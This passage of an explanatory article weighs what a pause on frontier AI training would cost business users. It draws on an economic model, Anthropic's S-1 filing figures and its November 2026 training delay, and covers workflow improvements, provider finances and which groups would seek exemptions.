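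He warns that the numbers depend on "fairly arbitrary assumptions", and some of them are extreme. In the model, without a pause, economic growth reaches 30% a year by 2040, and AI revenue reaches about $200 trillion. He presents this growth rate mainly as what investors would predict in 2028. In one line of the output, the AI sector's implied loss of market value is $840 trillion, more than 11 times the model's figure for the entire S&P 500. The model is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

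### Why a fall in share prices isn't a loss of service

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn in future, so its price can fall a long way while the company's customers notice nothing. A standard formula for a steadily growing company is:

*value = next year's profit / (return investors want − expected growth)*

Suppose an AI company will earn $100 million next year, investors want a 10% annual return, and they expect profits to grow by 6% a year. The company is worth $100 million / (0.10 − 0.06), or $2.5 billion. If a pause lowers expected growth to 5%, the company's value falls 20%, to $2 billion. Investors bear that loss, but the company still earns $100 million next year and still serves its customers' requests.

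McCluskey's own revenue figures fit this. Customers would spend $911 billion on AI in 2028, when the pause begins, slightly less than the $930 billion in 2027. In 2029 they would spend $1.22 trillion.

Without a pause, customers would have bought $1.52 trillion worth of AI in 2028, about $600 billion more than with one. Sellers would lose that revenue, but customers would still have the money. Their loss would be the difference between what the extra AI would have been worth to them and its price. The model doesn't estimate that difference.

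Companies outside the AI industry are probably the model's best stand-in for business users. Their shares fall by 12% at first, but a year later they are only 0.6% below where they started, while shares in AI developers are still down by 64% and those in chip companies by about half. These figures are measured against share prices before the pause, so they leave out any growth that better models would have brought.

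McCluskey also expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, partly because AI companies would borrow less during a pause. On a loan of $1 million, the difference is $40,000 a year. If the claims firm had such a loan, the lower rate would save it more than the $36,000 a year it stood to gain from a better model.

These figures exclude any harm that a pause might prevent. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Business users would bear some of the losses from such an incident, so a full account would have to weigh the reduced risk against the delayed upgrades.

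### What businesses could still improve

Suppose a pause fixed the weights of today's best models but let every business keep using them. Each team could also fine-tune a model every year with up to 1% of the computation used to train it originally. How much of AI's expected benefit would businesses lose after one year, and after five?

They could still improve the software that chooses the model's documents, gives it tools and checks its answers. They could also reorganise their work. At the claims firm, about 100 claims a day go to a person, many because a garage's scan is hard to read. If the firm persuaded garages to fill in a web form, it might halve that number. At five minutes a claim, this would save about four hours of work a day without any change to the model. Fine-tuning the model on the firm's past claims might slightly reduce the number of claims that still go to a person.

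Many companies seem to have a lot of this work left to do. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. These companies may not have learned to use the AI they bought, or the models may not be good enough for the jobs that would save a lot of money. In the second case, better workflows would help much less.

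Anthropic's existing customers have found more to do with its models. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention is about 900%. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's earlier spending, normally from a year before, so a group that spent $10,000 then would be spending about $90,000 now. But Anthropic released several stronger models over that year, so the figure can't show how much spending would have grown with only the old ones.

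The cost of a training-only pause changes with time. In an invented example, a business gets $100,000 a year of value from AI. Better workflows raise this by 20% a year, and new models raise it by a further 30% a year.

| Years into the pause | Yearly value with new models | Yearly value with today's models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $156,000 | $120,000 | $36,000 |
| 2 | $243,000 | $144,000 | $99,000 |
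| 5 | $924,000 | $249,000 | $675,000 |

After five years, the business gets two and a half times as much from AI as it did at the start, but it has lost 73% of what it could have had without the pause. Both figures are correct, so a supporter of the pause could cite the first and an opponent the second.

The 20% is also a high estimate over five years, because a firm can redesign its forms only a limited number of times and usually makes the easiest changes first. But new models would probably add much less than 30% a year to work like reading claims.

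### A pause aimed only at the riskiest abilities

A narrower rule could leave businesses with more improvements than a ban on all stronger models. The narrower rule would stop developers from training models to do AI research, design AI chips or carry out long strategic plans, because those abilities could lead to systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Developers could still train stronger models for biology, mathematics or insurance.

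The case for this approach starts from how uneven AI's abilities are. A model becomes good at a subject largely because its developer has paid for examples and practice tasks in it. Developers now spend heavily on programming and AI research. If a rule barred that work, they might move the money and chips to other fields, and some businesses could get better models sooner than they would have without a pause. AI companies would also have less reason to break the rule, since they could still sell improved products.

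Supporters concede that this kind of pause would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for very large data centres because they are difficult to hide, but under the narrow rule they would have to keep checking which data and practice tasks went into every large training run. A developer could say that practice in AI research also makes a model better at biology, and inspectors might struggle to disprove this.

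The benefits would also shrink over time. If AI systems can speed up AI research, forbidding them to do so would eventually leave models for medicine and insurance less capable than they would have been. The narrow rule might also do little for makers of coding tools, because an agent that can spend a week building a payroll system has many of the skills it would need to build software for training AI. Regulators would have trouble allowing one and forbidding the other.

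### Whether providers could afford to keep old models running

Existing models are useful to businesses during a pause only if providers can afford to run them. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures because it plans to sell shares to the public. The latest are in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on November 2. The interim accounts are unaudited.

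Serving customers looks very profitable by itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and development of future models, and made an operating loss of $693 million overall. If it had cut the research computing by 90%, as McCluskey assumes for training, it would have made a profit of about $8 billion. At half the price, the same sales would still have brought in more than three times the cost of serving them.

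Anthropic couldn't make that saving immediately, because it has committed to buying computing capacity years ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion of the commitments are for the period through 2030, and nearly all the rest are for 2031 to 2045. Some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

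In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion. If a pause began now and revenue stayed at that level until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion:

*$16.96 billion × 17 quarters ≈ $288 billion*

That is $159 billion less than the commitments for the same period, not counting staff pay. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, which wouldn't quite cover the gap.

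Revenue might well keep growing, though. McCluskey projects that AI revenue would stay roughly flat for the first year of a pause and then rise by about a third a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $490 billion by the end of 2030, which would cover its computing but leave little for everything else. It could also cut its computing bill, since about $214 billion of its total commitments can be cancelled or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity, which it could presumably drop first.

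Anthropic tells investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. By the company's own account, its recent growth came from new models and products that led customers to use more AI, which suggests that a long pause would slow sales. Customers could also leave quickly. Usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

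Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had become weaker relative to its competitors'. If he is right, Anthropic's sales depend largely on whether its models are better than OpenAI's, and a pause that bound every developer would stop the gap between them from widening. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A universal pause would remove that danger, but a pause that bound only Anthropic would increase it.

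Price cuts could be a bigger problem. Lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts cut Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. During a pause, a provider couldn't escape a price war by releasing a better model. If the rules let weaker developers train up to today's best level, several companies would soon be selling very similar models. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was already "existential".

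A training-only pause would hurt providers in ways that would mostly help their customers. If every developer cut its training, many chips would become available, and the price of running existing models would fall. Customers might also be more willing to sign long contracts. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the software company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody could make a three- or five-year bet on AI because a competitor might leap ahead at any time. A pause would make that bet safer, and Anthropic already offers discounts to customers who commit to several years.

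A provider that ran out of money might still keep its models running, because a model that earns several times what it costs to run is worth keeping, whoever ends up owning the company. An old snapshot with few customers doesn't earn that much, so a provider under financial pressure would probably retire it first. The pinned businesses that care least about upgrades could then be the first to lose their service.

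### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic took two steps that resemble a very small pause. It put off pre-training its next model from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The training delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

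Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't support a general pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He does want developers to slow down, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Existing customers lost nothing when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model, because its current models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. That move could set back later releases by more than the six-week delay.

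No customer appears to have complained publicly in the first few days, which is unsurprising because training a model takes months and nobody outside the company would have used this one until well into 2027. Even then, a six-week wait would matter little to most firms. If the next model were worth $3,000 a month to the claims firm, the delay would cost it roughly $4,000 if it upgraded immediately. It would probably lose nothing, because it wouldn't have migrated in the first six weeks.

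The halt to releases could affect customers sooner than the training delay, but they can still buy the newest models from OpenAI or Google. If some of them leave, their departure will be weak evidence of how a pause that applied to every developer would affect customers. It will also be hard to tell whether the release halt or the training delay made them leave.

Investors seemed untroubled, as Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In McCluskey's model, by contrast, a two-year pause immediately cuts the value of the leading AI developers by 69%. The two results are compatible because investors could see that Anthropic planned to resume in January. They may even have thought that better security would make the company worth more.

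The delay mattered more to Anthropic as a competitor than to its business users. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could therefore be a large part of a company's lead. Some people want much longer pauses. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. After several years, even firms that rarely upgrade would start to notice the slowdown.

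### Who would bear the cost and ask for exemptions

A long pause would harm some groups more than others, and each group would want the rules to protect it from different things. The entries below are judgements about a pause that binds all developers.

| Group | Main loss | Possible gain | Likely request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses on pinned models | Later improvements; perhaps the old model itself | Lower prices; fewer forced migrations | A guarantee that existing models stay available |
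| Makers of coding tools | Stronger models that would bring in new work | Lower prices for the models they use | Permission to keep improving models at programming |
| Model providers | Growth they need to pay for long contracts | Lower training costs; no stronger rivals | Permission to finish runs already under way and train smaller models |
| Investors in AI | Much of the value of expected growth | Less risk of a ruinous accident | A short pause with a fixed end date |

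Businesses on pinned models would probably lobby the least of these groups. The claims firm's AI bill is small, so it has little reason to pay a lobbyist, but it could still lose out if a provider under financial pressure retired its model early. A rule requiring providers to keep models running, or to release the weights of any they withdrew, would protect firms like this one. Providers would object to keeping models running because it ties up chips. They would also object to releasing weights, because rivals could use them and nobody could recall them if they turned out to be dangerous.

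The customers that spend the most on AI would have far more influence. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in revenue over a year, and more than 1,900 each brought in at least $1 million. Many of these customers are probably software companies or heavy users of coding agents, which have the most to gain from stronger models.

Makers of coding tools could reasonably argue that a better programming model helps thousands of ordinary businesses. But much of AI research is also programming, so an exemption for programming might allow the improvements that the pause was meant to stop. Regulators would therefore have to refuse an exemption to one of the groups with the strongest commercial case for it.

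Providers would press hardest for rules that also bind their competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't pace its development alone and wants the whole industry to do so. A provider with heavy commitments might also ask governments to help it get out of its computing contracts. That would move some of the cost to cloud companies and chipmakers, whose shares already do badly in McCluskey's model.

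McCluskey expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause". He expects voters worried about losing their jobs to push the other way, but doesn't try to predict which side would win. Some of those voters work for the businesses that would ask for better models. A clerk who checks the claims firm's 100 difficult claims a day could keep that job longer during a pause, and the firm would count the clerk's wages as part of the pause's cost.
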